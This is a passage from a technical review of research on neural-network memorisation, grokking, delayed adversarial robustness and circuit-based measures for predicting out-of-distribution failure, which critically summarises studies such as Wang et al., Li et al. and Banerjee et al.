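$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathrm{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathrm{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once among $n$ examples is $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once.

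His numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the frequency of the $i$th most common subpopulation is proportional to $1/i$. $\tau_1$ is then about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the training examples are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, the optimal error rate is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

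The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a mislabelled example is the only one of its kind, the given label is still the learner's best guess. If the example belongs to a well-represented subpopulation, the other examples show the correct label, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for evidence of this in real image classifiers by training thousands of networks on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of images at random. The memorised images were therefore somewhat more useful than average, even though they included outliers and mislabelled photographs.

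They also searched for individual memorised images that raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 points. They found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an effect this large. The two images in a pair usually looked alike, as the theory predicts.

Feldman's theorem concerns test inputs from the training distribution, but memorisation could matter more after a covariate shift. Suppose that a subpopulation makes up 1 in 50,000 training inputs and 1 in 10 inputs after the shift. Getting it wrong lowers accuracy by 0.002 percentage points before the shift and by 10 points afterwards. A network that had stored its one training example of that subpopulation would be more robust to this shift than one that had learned only the common patterns.

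The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings extend to more typical data sets, and that memorising errors may do harm when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), however, goes further than Feldman and argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of them.

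### Combining two facts

A network needs both stored facts and a general rule to answer a question that combines two facts. To answer "When was Barack's wife born?", it has to find that Barack's wife is Michelle and then find Michelle's year of birth. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied whether transformers can learn to do this without writing out the intermediate step.

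The researchers invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random relations to other entities, which made 40,000 single facts. The network trained on all of these facts and on many two-step questions, none of which used a reserved 5% of the facts. The researchers then tested it on two kinds of new question. In-distribution (ID) questions combined ordinary facts in pairs that the network had not seen. Out-of-distribution (OOD) questions combined reserved facts, which the network knew individually but had never had to combine.

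In the main experiment, the network reached more than 99% accuracy on its training questions after about 14,000 steps, but no more than 9.2% on new ID questions. With about 50 times as much training, ID accuracy approached 100%, which is another case of grokking. OOD accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps. Using a larger network or more training questions per fact sped up learning on the ID questions but did not raise OOD accuracy.

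The researchers traced the cause by swapping internal states between slightly different questions and recording when the answer changed. The lower layers of the network looked up the first fact and passed on the entity that links the two facts (Michelle, in the example). The upper layers then looked up the second fact. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers cannot use a fact that only the lower layers store. The network therefore needs a second copy, in the upper layers, of any fact it uses in the second step.

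Training pushes the network to store that second copy only for facts that appear as the second step of a training question, and the reserved facts never did. On OOD questions, the lower layers still found the right linking entity, but the upper layers had no second fact to retrieve.

The generalising circuit is much simpler than one that memorises every answer. The main experiment had 7.2 two-step training questions for each ordinary fact, or about 274,000 in all. Memorising these along with the 40,000 single facts would mean storing about 314,000 items, while the generalising circuit stores each fact at most twice. Yet it fails completely on the OOD questions, partly because it stores so little. Second copies of the reserved facts would require extra weight without improving any training answer, so weight decay discourages them.

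Wang and colleagues then made the last four layers share the weights of the first four, so that one stored copy of each fact could serve both steps. The network began to answer OOD questions correctly, although it learned them much more slowly than ID questions. This supports their explanation, because OOD accuracy improved when they changed where facts could be stored.

In a different task, the network had to compare two entities, for example by saying which of two people was older. It generalised to the 10% of facts that the researchers had reserved, without any change to its design. It looked up both ages in parallel in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact.

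The comparison circuit also worked for some facts the network had never been given. In a harder version, the researchers left out the reserved ages and supplied only some comparisons between those people and others. If Ann is older than someone aged 42 and younger than someone aged 44, she must be 43. The network inferred most of the missing ages during training and reached 99.3% accuracy on comparisons between two people whose ages it had not been given, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

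### High accuracy without the expected circuit

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, examined transformers that share weights across layers, using the same kind of task with 40,000 facts and 5% of them reserved. On questions involving reserved facts, the network went through three stages:

- By about 100,000 steps, it had learned its training questions.
- Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to find the right linking entity in its middle layers.
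- It then learned to use that entity to reach the final answer, and its accuracy levelled off after about 1 million steps.

The researchers avoided the long delay by adding training questions that paired a reserved fact with an ordinary one, with the reserved fact as the first step in some questions and the second step in others. The network then learned within 300,000 steps, and it reached every correct test answer through the right linking entity. He and colleagues conclude that grokking here is a slow process of connecting stored facts to a reasoning path that already exists for the ordinary facts.

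When the extra questions used reserved facts only in the second step, accuracy on the test questions still rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but the researchers did not find the correct linking entity in the middle layers. They call this "fake grokking". Their method converts internal states into output scores, so it could miss an entity that the network represents in another form. The networks' behaviour when they had to learn new facts is better evidence that they work differently.

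For that test, the researchers further trained several finished networks on 2,000 new facts, 8,000 old facts and the two-step questions that the old facts could answer. No two-step training question used a new fact. Networks with the expected circuit could often use a new fact straight away in the first step if the second step needed an old one. When the second step needed a new fact, they found the right linking entity but not the final answer. The "fake grokked" networks memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

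Weight sharing therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can use a stored fact wherever the rule needs it. One likely reason is that the network learned each new fact with the entity's name as input, but in the second step the input is an internal state that earlier layers computed for the entity. These results apply only to transformers that share weights, but they show that two networks with similar accuracy on the original test can differ in how well they handle a later change.

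### Altered problems and language models

Researchers rarely know the circuit in a large language model, so they often have to infer it from the model's behaviour. One way is to change the numbers in a problem that the model already solves. The model should still solve the problem if it has a general procedure, but fail if it has stored the answer.

A model may also use a collection of heuristics, such as one that gets the last digit of a sum and another that estimates its size. It would then succeed on some altered problems and fail on others. Barron and White's smallest network was between a table and a general procedure, since it filled in missing single-digit sums but failed on larger numbers. They describe its success as "narrow extrapolation within the training domain".

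Barron and White also cite Nezhurina and others (2025), in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus failed badly on simple reasoning tasks designed to test generalisation. By contrast, they cite Maltoni and Ferrara (2024), in which a small transformer trained on binary arithmetic learned to generalise to 7-bit addition and multiplication. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus date from 2023 and 2024, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

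Wang and colleagues also tried their harder comparison task on language models of the same period. They put the facts in the prompt, so the models had to search through thousands of them. GPT-4-Turbo scored between 31.3% and 33.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro between 11.3% and 37.3%. When Gemini had to write out its reasoning, it often concluded that the question had no definite answer. The small transformer's 99.3% is not directly comparable, because that model had trained extensively on the same facts. The comparison is better evidence of how hard it is to search a long prompt than of whether the language models store answers or use rules.

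Failure on an altered problem is also hard to interpret. The model may have no rule, it may misread the new version, or a memorised answer to the familiar version may override its rule. Success is easier to interpret. If the training data contained nothing like the altered version, the model cannot have memorised the answer, but it may still be using heuristics that happen to cover that version rather than a general procedure.

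### Delayed robustness

Robustness to adversarial perturbations can also appear late in training. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tested networks throughout training on adversarially altered test inputs. Accuracy on these inputs often began to rise long after ordinary test accuracy had levelled off, a pattern they call delayed robustness.

In one run, a ResNet-18 learning to classify CIFAR-10 photographs began to resist attacks after about 10,000 steps. By 200,000 steps its accuracy under attack was almost as high as its ordinary accuracy. The researchers saw similar delays in other image networks and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. They tried several limits on how much an attack could change any input value, from 0.03 to 0.20.

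Their explanation depends on the geometry of ReLU networks. Each neuron is inactive when its input is negative and active when it is positive. The boundaries between these states divide the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. For example, the function $\max(0,x) + \max(0,x-1)$ has three regions, with slopes of 0, 1 and 2.

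The researchers use a measure called local complexity to estimate how many of these boundaries pass close to a data point $x$. They choose perpendicular directions $v_p$, usually 25, and for each one place a pair of points at $x \pm r v_p$, where $r$ is small. They pass all the points through the network and count the neurons that are active for some points and inactive for others.

Local complexity typically fell at the start of training, rose while the network was fitting its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, the boundaries between regions moved away from the data points and gathered near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. In one network trained on digits, two patches of input space near the decision boundary contained about 88,000 and 123,000 regions, while two patches of the same size further away contained about 32,000 and 33,000. The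 second fall always began before the delayed rise in accuracy under attack.

Low local complexity does not by itself make a network robust, because it counts changes in slope regardless of how steep the slopes are. The function $100x$ never changes slope, but changing its input by 0.03 changes its output by 3. The link with robustness therefore has to come from how training shapes the whole function.

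### Massive activations

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism that moves the boundaries away from the data. Massive activations are a few internal values that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first noticed them in language models, and Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in image networks, including non-transformers.

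The mechanism follows from the formula for the distance between an internal vector $x$ and the boundary of a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$:

$$\frac{|w^{\top}x + b|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

If $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b = 0$ and $x = (0.1, 0.1)$, the distance from $x$ to the neuron's boundary is 0.14. Raising the first value of $x$ to 100 increases the distance to about 60, so a small change to $x$ can no longer switch the neuron on or off. The researchers prove that a large enough value keeps a small ball of inputs away from every boundary in the network. Their proof assumes that every neuron has a large enough weight on that value, and it doesn't cover attention or normalisation layers, which transformers use.

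In their experiments, massive activations, lower local complexity and higher accuracy under attack emerged together. They used AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that is harder to resist than the one Humayun and colleagues mainly used. The size limits were:

- 0.03 for a network trained on handwritten digits;
- 0.0025 for a ResNet-18 and two vision transformers trained on photographs;
- 0.01 for a small GPT trained on Shakespeare;
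- 0.001 for Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters.

The attack on the language models altered the numerical vectors that represent the words rather than the text itself. For photographs, the limit on the size of the attack was a twelfth of the smallest limit in the earlier study, so these results do not confirm that the earlier gains on photographs would survive a stronger attack of the size used in that study.

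To test whether massive activations cause the effect, the researchers zeroed the four or six largest activations in three networks and compared this with zeroing the same number at random. The table shows each network's accuracy and the share of its predictions that stayed the same under attack.

| Network | Measure | Intact | Largest zeroed | Random zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | Accuracy | 71.9% | 59.4% | 71.7% |
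| | Unchanged under attack | 39.8% | 21.9% | 38.8% |
| Small GPT | Accuracy | 63.5% | 26.0% | 63.7% |
| | Unchanged under attack | 59.4% | 2.0% | 57.3% |
| Pythia 160M | Accuracy | 41.2% | 21.1% | 40.6% |
| | Unchanged under attack | 6.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |

Zeroing the largest activations also raised local complexity in all three networks, from 11.7 to 43.1 in the small GPT. This is good evidence that massive activations keep the boundaries away from the data. The evidence about robustness is weaker, because zeroing them also seriously reduced ordinary accuracy, and a damaged network may change its predictions more easily for other reasons. Pythia 160M was far from robust even before this change, when the attack altered more than 93% of its predictions.

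### A smoother function or a better rule

Delayed robustness looks like grokking, but it isn't necessarily a sign that a generalising circuit has taken over. Humayun and colleagues treat each region as having its own circuit, because the same neurons are active throughout it, and they compare the late fall in local complexity to the cleanup phase in modular addition. But a generalising circuit of the kind that Nanda and colleagues found computes a rule across many regions, so a network may have fewer regions around a data point without having found a rule.

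Experiments with random labels suggest that networks often become smoother without learning a general rule. In networks trained on randomly labelled digits, local complexity also rose and then fell for a second time, and this happened later when there were more labels to memorise. Random labels follow no rule, so these networks can only have become smoother around answers they had stored. The lookup table in Bubeck and Sellke's theoretical work is also smooth but useless on new inputs.

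Timing and the effects of weight decay also suggest that the two processes differ. In the image networks, accuracy on new images levelled off before robustness appeared, so whatever let them generalise was already in place. Stronger weight decay made Wang and colleagues' networks grok sooner, but it delayed robustness in Humayun and colleagues' network trained on digits. Its effect on local complexity in that network was inconsistent.

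In modular addition, the late fall in local complexity coincides with grokking, so a better rule and a smoother function may develop together on some tasks. For the image networks, the evidence indicates only that the function became smoother around the data. That smoothness can help against small perturbations, but it is no reason to expect better performance on new combinations of facts or when a shortcut stops working.

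### When a generalising circuit is robust

A generalising circuit gives the right answer after a distribution shift only if the network encodes the new input in the form the circuit uses, the rule the circuit implements is still correct, and no other circuit overrides its answer.

The two-fact experiments show how encoding can fail. The networks had a rule for combining facts and had stored the necessary facts, but those facts were not available to the part of the circuit that had to use them. Adversarial perturbations can cause a similar failure. If a network reads two handwritten digits and adds them, an attacker who makes it read a 3 as an 8 will make the sum wrong even if the addition circuit is perfect.

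Concept shift makes a learned rule wrong. Suppose that a network has learned addition modulo 113 perfectly and the task changes to addition modulo 97, using numbers from 0 to 96. The old rule is still right when the sum is below 97, which is true of 4,753 of the 9,409 pairs, and wrong for all the others. Its accuracy therefore falls to 50.5%. A complete table of the old answers would have the same accuracy.

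Even if the network has the right rule and a valid encoding, its answer depends on the total output of all its circuits. If the generalising circuit adds 10 to the logit of the right answer and a memorising circuit adds 12 to the logit of a wrong one, the network gives the wrong answer. Liu and Lu's networks had this problem, since their accuracy on new pairs became nearly perfect once the researchers removed the memorised part. A shortcut circuit can override the rule in the same way, and nobody would notice during training if the two agreed on every training example.

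## Predicting failure from a model's circuits

If a shortcut agrees with the intended rule on every training example, a network's answers on such examples cannot show which one it uses, but its internal computation might. Several research groups have therefore tried to predict OOD behaviour from a model's circuits instead of from a single number for its complexity. He and colleagues' "fake grokked" networks are one reason to try this, because their accuracy on the original test did not show that they would be unable to combine new facts.

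### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Wattenberg and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. A counting rule accepts strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The string "(())" satisfies both rules, "(()" satisfies neither, and "())(" satisfies only the counting rule.

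Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so the labels fitted both. All the networks reached at least 99% ID accuracy. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. A network accepts these strings if it only counts brackets and rejects them if it checks the nesting.

The networks had one to three layers and differed in weight decay, starting weights, the order of the training data and the number of attention heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that determines how much the network draws on each earlier position when processing a given one. On the new strings, one group followed the counting rule and another mostly followed the nesting rule. A third group, all single-layer networks without weight decay, accepted any string that began with an opening bracket.

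To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention on familiar strings. They defined the depth at each position as the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. For "())(", the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. A string with equal numbers of each bracket breaks the nesting rule exactly when its depth falls below zero. Some heads separated the positions with negative depth from the others, giving one group more attention than the other. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

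Networks with at least one hierarchical head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the OOD strings. Knowing whether a network had these heads improved predictions of whether it would follow the rule, even after accounting for depth and other training settings. ID accuracy was nearly perfect in every network, so it cannot explain the result.

However, some of these heads seem to work against the rule they predict. Negative-depth heads attend to positions with depth below zero, where a string breaks the nesting rule. Sign-matching heads attend to positions whose depth has the same sign as the final depth, with zero counting as positive. The OOD strings all end at depth zero, so on them these heads attend to the positions that don't break the rule. Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching kind, 9% had only the negative-depth kind and 8% had both.

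The researchers tested the effect of attention by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks with negative-depth heads became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, while networks with sign-matching heads became better. The change affected all the heads at once, so it does not isolate the effect of any one head. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction after the shift.

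A correlation can therefore give a correct prediction without identifying the mechanism. But it may fail for a network unlike those in the pool, where the same side effect may not appear.

### Predicting single answers

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's answer to a particular question is correct. One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. It requires the same two comparisons in dollars or liras, but changing the currency makes the model less accurate.

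The first step is to find where the model stores an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. The researchers call this a causal variable. They take the model's internal vectors for two familiar prompts, $r_{base}$ and $r_{src}$, and replace part of the first with the corresponding part of the second:

$$r_{new} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{base} + Q^{\top}Q\,r_{src}.$$

The rows of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that define the part to replace, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The researchers adjust $Q$ until the replacement changes the model's answer the way changing the variable should. For example, if the price is too low in the first prompt but high enough in the second, the answer to the first should change from "no" to "yes", provided the price is also below the upper limit.

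Their more successful method, counterfactual simulation, then copies the variable from an unfamiliar prompt into runs of the model on several familiar prompts. Suppose the model answers "yes" to an unfamiliar question about liras. If the copied variable also makes it answer "yes" on the familiar prompts, the model is probably still using the same mechanism, and the method gives the original answer a high score. If the model mostly answers "no" on the familiar prompts, something else must have led to the original answer. A second method, value probing, measures how far the variable is from the boundary between its possible values.

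Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, including exam questions and factual recall. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for guessing. Counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which used the model's confidence or internal features selected without testing their causal role.

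To use these methods, researchers need familiar examples with known answers and a causal account of how the model solves the task. For some of the more open-ended tasks, they had only a partial account.

Counterfactual simulation could also miss an error that occurs before the model computes the variable. Suppose the model encodes 18 liras as 13 and so computes that the price lies between 10 and 15. Copying that variable into the familiar runs would still produce "yes", so the wrong answer would get a high score. The method is better at detecting that a model has stopped using a mechanism than at detecting that the mechanism's input is badly encoded.

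### The circuit alignment score

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compared image classifiers. Their circuit alignment score is high when a network uses similar circuits for the same class in different domains, and different circuits for different classes. Their main data set, PACS, has four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, each showing the same seven kinds of object. They trained each network on three domains and used the fourth as the OOD test.

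To find the circuit for a class, they switched off one neuron at a time and measured how much the network's score for the class changed on images from that class. For PACS, they kept the 30 neurons with the largest effects in each layer they examined. They then connected two neurons in successive layers if switching off the first changed the activity of the second by more than a small threshold. The neurons and the connections between them form a graph.

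A graph kernel measures how similar two such graphs are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers mainly used one that counts the small branching patterns two graphs share. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one domain and the circuit for class $j$ in another, the score is

$$\mathrm{CAS} = \bar{S}_{\mathrm{same}} - \bar{S}_{\mathrm{diff}},$$

where $\bar{S}_{\mathrm{same}}$ is the average of $S_{ii}$ over all classes and $\bar{S}_{\mathrm{diff}}$ is the average of $S_{ij}$ over all pairs of different classes.

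Suppose the only classes are dogs and horses. If the similarity between a network's circuits for photographs and paintings is 0.8 for dogs and 0.7 for horses, the first average is 0.75. If the similarities between dog and horse circuits are 0.2 and 0.3, the second average is 0.25, and the score is 0.5.

The pool had 48 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rank the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. On PACS, the correlation between the alignment score and out-of-distribution accuracy averaged 0.88. CKA, the best of three measures that compare activations instead of circuits, reached 0.58.

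ID accuracy is a harder rival to beat than CKA, and it is much cheaper to measure. Banerjee and colleagues also tested it, along with several complexity measures, on PACS and two larger image collections:

| Measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit alignment score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| ID accuracy | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| PAC-Bayes (size of the weights and their tolerance to change) | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
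| Path norm (size of the weights along paths through the network) | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Sharpness | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Spectral complexity (how far each layer can stretch its input) | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

The advantage over ID accuracy is 0.15 on PACS, half the advantage over CKA. The complexity measures did badly, but the pool of networks put them at a disadvantage because weight norms and sharpness are hard to compare across architectures. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already found that sharpness can mislead when a pool mixes different groups of networks.

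Differences between training methods also contribute to the correlation between alignment score and OOD accuracy. Both were low in networks with standard training and high in networks trained with invariant risk minimisation, which encourages features that predict the label in the same way in every domain. The correlation was still between 0.91 and 0.95 within a single architecture when cartoons were the OOD test, so differences between architectures don't fully explain it.

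But no two networks in the pool differed only in their random seed, unlike Andriushchenko and colleagues' BERT models. Banerjee and colleagues point out that ranking such similar networks would require many more domains.

### What the alignment score requires

The method uses no target-domain data, but the abstract's claim that it makes predictions "from a trained model's weights alone" is misleading. The researchers need labelled images from the source domains to find the neurons that matter for each class. They also train small modules, called adapters, inside a frozen pretrained network. The circuits consist of neurons in these adapters and, for the vision transformer, some attention heads. An engineer therefore cannot calculate a score for an arbitrary set of weights.

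The images must also come from several domains. When Banerjee and colleagues used images from only one, the correlation with OOD accuracy was between 0.39 and 0.52. The score would therefore be of little use to a hospital with data from a single site.

Even comparing circuits across several domains is not enough to predict failure if the domains all share a shortcut. If dogs stood on grass in every photograph, painting and cartoon, a network might use the same grass detector in all three styles. Its circuits would match well across the styles, but it would still fail on a dog indoors.

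The method may also work less well in practice than the main results suggest, because they use the best number of neurons per layer for each dataset, and finding that number this way requires labelled OOD data. On PACS, the correlation was 0.71 with 5 neurons per layer, 0.88 with 30 and 0.83 with 164. The best number was 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet. The researchers also suggest another way to choose the number, which is to keep the fewest neurons that nearly preserve the network's accuracy. Tuning doesn't account for the whole advantage, since 10 neurons per layer still gave a correlation of 0.79 on PACS.

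The source of the OOD accuracies is also unclear. The main text describes testing each network on the style left out of training, but according to a footnote, the true accuracies come from DomainBed, a public repository. If they came from other networks trained in the same general way, the correlation would be weaker evidence about the networks whose circuits the researchers examined.

The paper's ranking guarantee is narrower than it first appears. For two networks, let $m$ be the difference between their average scores over all possible domains, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of this difference from one domain to another. If $M$ domains are drawn at random, the probability of ranking the two networks in the wrong order is at most

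$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M m^2}.$$

If $m$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.1, this is 1/3 for three domains and 1/100 for a hundred. But the "right order" here is the order of the networks' average alignment scores. To draw conclusions about OOD accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a network with higher OOD accuracy always has a higher average score. This assumption is the claim at issue, so the theorem cannot support it. The measured correlations are evidence that it is roughly true for these networks, and the researchers accept that it holds only approximately.

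They also argue that a network with perfect accuracy in every domain must have matching circuits. The proof assumes that some inputs could occur in both domains, but they measured almost no overlap between photographs and sketches. The proof also requires a graph kernel that ignores differences between circuits that compute the same function, but elsewhere they criticise activation measures such as CKA for failing to detect those differences.

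### Circuits in vision transformers

*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced two circuit measures for vision transformers. Dependency Depth Bias helps an engineer choose between models before deployment, and the Circuit Shift Score monitors one model afterwards. Both use images from the new domain but not their labels. Their correlation with performance was higher than that of existing measures, by an average of 13.4% for Dependency Depth Bias and 34.1% for the Circuit Shift Score.

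For the first measure, the researchers fine-tuned transformers that started from random weights or from one of five kinds of pretraining. They varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. The shifts were between styles in PACS, between hospitals and between wildlife camera locations.

The supplement to *Inside-Out* gives separate results for each of the 12 ways of training on one PACS style and testing on another. The average rank correlation with OOD accuracy was 0.90 for the version of Dependency Depth Bias measured at the network's output, 0.88 for ID accuracy, and 0.07 for sharpness. On this data set, the circuit measure was barely better than ID accuracy at ranking models. Its advantage was clearer in straight-line fits predicting the level of OOD accuracy, where its average $R^2$ was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for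 ID accuracy.

In-distribution (ID) accuracy may have predicted performance after the shift well because some of the models were much worse than others. On PACS, transformers that started from random weights averaged 48% accuracy in distribution and 20% after the shift. Those that started from OpenAI's CLIP averaged 92% and 70%. Almost any measure of general quality would separate these two groups.

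Choosing between well-pretrained models is harder. Transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of photographs, averaged 97% ID accuracy and 68% OOD accuracy, which was better than the CLIP group in distribution but slightly worse after the shift.

The supplement also includes RankMe, an estimate of the effective rank of a network's feature vectors. RankMe correlated positively with OOD accuracy for nine of the style changes, but negatively for all three in which the new images were sketches. The relation depends on the shift, as it does in the other evidence on low-dimensional features.

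The Circuit Shift Score compares the circuits that one model uses on familiar and new images. One version uses the Jaccard distance,

$$1 - \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|},$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the sets of connections in the two circuits. If each circuit has 100 connections and they share 80, there are 120 different connections in total, and the distance is 1 − 80/120, or 0.33. A larger distance suggests a greater loss of accuracy. The researchers calibrated the score with artificial changes to images, such as fog, blur and cartoon effects.

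Banerjee and colleagues tested this score on their own vision transformers. It reached a correlation of 0.98 on PACS, compared with 0.91 for their alignment score. However, it used images from the new domain and validation data covering OOD cases, while the alignment score used only the source domains.

### Modularity and new combinations

A network may handle new combinations of familiar parts better if it represents each part separately. In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi measure this separation with a compositional modularity index, based on how consistently a network's internal representations respond when one part of the input changes. For example, replacing "walk" with "jump" should change the representations in much the same way in "walk twice" as in "walk left".

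They calculated the index by activation patching, which copies internal values from one input's run into another's. They tested four transformer architectures, including one with a modular design, on SCAN and COGS, two benchmarks that test models on new combinations. The index had a correlation of 0.94 with OOD accuracy. They also proved that, if the index is at least $M_0$ on the training data, new combinations add at most a constant times $1 - M_0$ to the ordinary gap between training and test performance, apart from standard statistical terms. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) proposes a related measure, based on whether a model's internal states combine in the same way as the expressions they represent.

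Four architectures are a small sample for a general claim. One result for each architecture on each benchmark would give eight data points, and a correlation of 0.94 would then have a p-value of about 0.0005. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a p-value below one in a million, which by the standard test requires at least 14 points at this correlation. Some of the points must therefore share both an architecture and a benchmark, and those points are not independent evidence about how architectures differ.

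The correlation also does not show what causes the difference in OOD accuracy. A modular design could raise both the index and OOD accuracy, even if differences in modularity between networks of the same design had no effect on accuracy. To test this, researchers would need to compare many networks with the same architecture but different degrees of modularity.

### What an extracted circuit leaves out

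A circuit extracted from a network is a simplified account of what the network does. Researchers keep the components that matter on the data they have and leave out the rest, some of which may become important after a distribution shift. Suppose one component raises the score of a wrong answer only when there is snow in the picture. If no training image contains snow, removing this component doesn't change the network's output on any of them, so an extraction method that uses those images will miss it.

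Li and colleagues found something similar in the single-layer networks that accepted any string beginning with an opening bracket. On familiar data, this heuristic would have misclassified half of the invalid strings, yet the networks were more than 99% accurate. They had apparently learned to suppress the heuristic on familiar strings, but it still determined their answers on new ones. An account based only on the networks' ID behaviour would probably have omitted the heuristic.

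Making every head attend equally to all earlier positions lowered ID accuracy by only 0.5% on average but changed OOD accuracy substantially. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. If so, a component that seems unimportant on the training distribution may still matter after the shift.

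Some heads changed roles on the OOD strings. There, 23% of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings no longer met the definition, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads became negative-depth heads. The presence of hierarchical heads still helped to predict the rule, even though a description of what each head did on familiar strings could be wrong on OOD strings.

Extracted circuits can be inaccurate even without a distribution shift. The supplement to *Inside-Out* compares extraction methods by how closely circuits of different sizes reproduce the full network's output. On ImageNet, the methods' error scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.59, compared with 0.73 for randomly chosen connections (zero is a perfect match). For a small transformer trained on coloured digits, two of the methods did worse than random choice. A prediction based on circuits therefore depends partly on how researchers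 extract them.

Banerjee and colleagues partly address these concerns. They repeatedly extracted circuits from different random subsets of the same domain in PACS. The average dissimilarity between these circuits was 0.096, compared with 0.501 between circuits from different domains, so most of the difference between domains is not sampling noise. They also used an image generator to change paintings gradually into photographs, and the alignment score fell steadily as the change increased. These tests are evidence that the method is consistent, but it could still miss the same component every time.

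Examining the shifted inputs reduces this problem. Counterfactual simulation checks whether a known mechanism still produces the answer to each new question, and the Circuit Shift Score uses a new circuit extracted from the new images. Both could detect a change that did not occur on the source data, but only once someone has examples of the shifted inputs.

### Circuit structure and circuit complexity

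Most of these measures describe a circuit's structure, meaning which components take part and how they are connected. A circuit's complexity is the amount of information needed to specify that structure. Circuits with very different complexity can have the same alignment score. For example, if one network uses the same 50 connections for dogs in every style, and another uses the same 5,000, both get a similarity of 1 for dogs.

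Banerjee and colleagues' results also cannot show whether smaller circuits are more robust, because their extraction method keeps a fixed number of neurons in each layer, which largely removes differences in circuit size. The Circuit Shift Score measures how much a circuit changes, and counterfactual simulation measures whether a mechanism still determines the answer. Neither gives a circuit a better score for being simpler.

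Modularity is more closely related to description length. Suppose a network has to respond to every combination of 10 verbs and 10 modifiers. Storing each combination takes 100 entries, while storing the verbs and modifiers separately takes 20, plus a rule for combining them. The modular solution may therefore be both shorter and better at new combinations. But the modularity index measures how consistently the parts behave, and a consistent response to each part could still take many bits to describe.

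Li and colleagues' experiment shows another difficulty with predicting behaviour from simplicity. Weight decay made two-layer networks more likely to follow the nesting rule, but one-layer and three-layer networks more likely to follow the counting rule. If weight decay favours the simpler solution, then which rule is simpler depends on the network's depth. Hierarchical heads were associated with the nesting rule in both the two-layer and three-layer networks.

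## How to test the link

The evidence so far cannot settle how model complexity relates to robustness, or how memorising and generalising circuits differ in robustness. Many comparisons of complexity and robustness used networks that also had different in-distribution accuracy, and most comparisons of the two kinds of circuit used only one kind of shift.

A better study would have two parts. In the first, researchers would measure the complexity of many networks with equal in-distribution (ID) accuracy and compare that complexity with the networks' performance under several shifts. In the second, they would build networks with known circuits and test them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. Both designs below are proposals, but much of the method comes from earlier studies.

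### What earlier comparisons found

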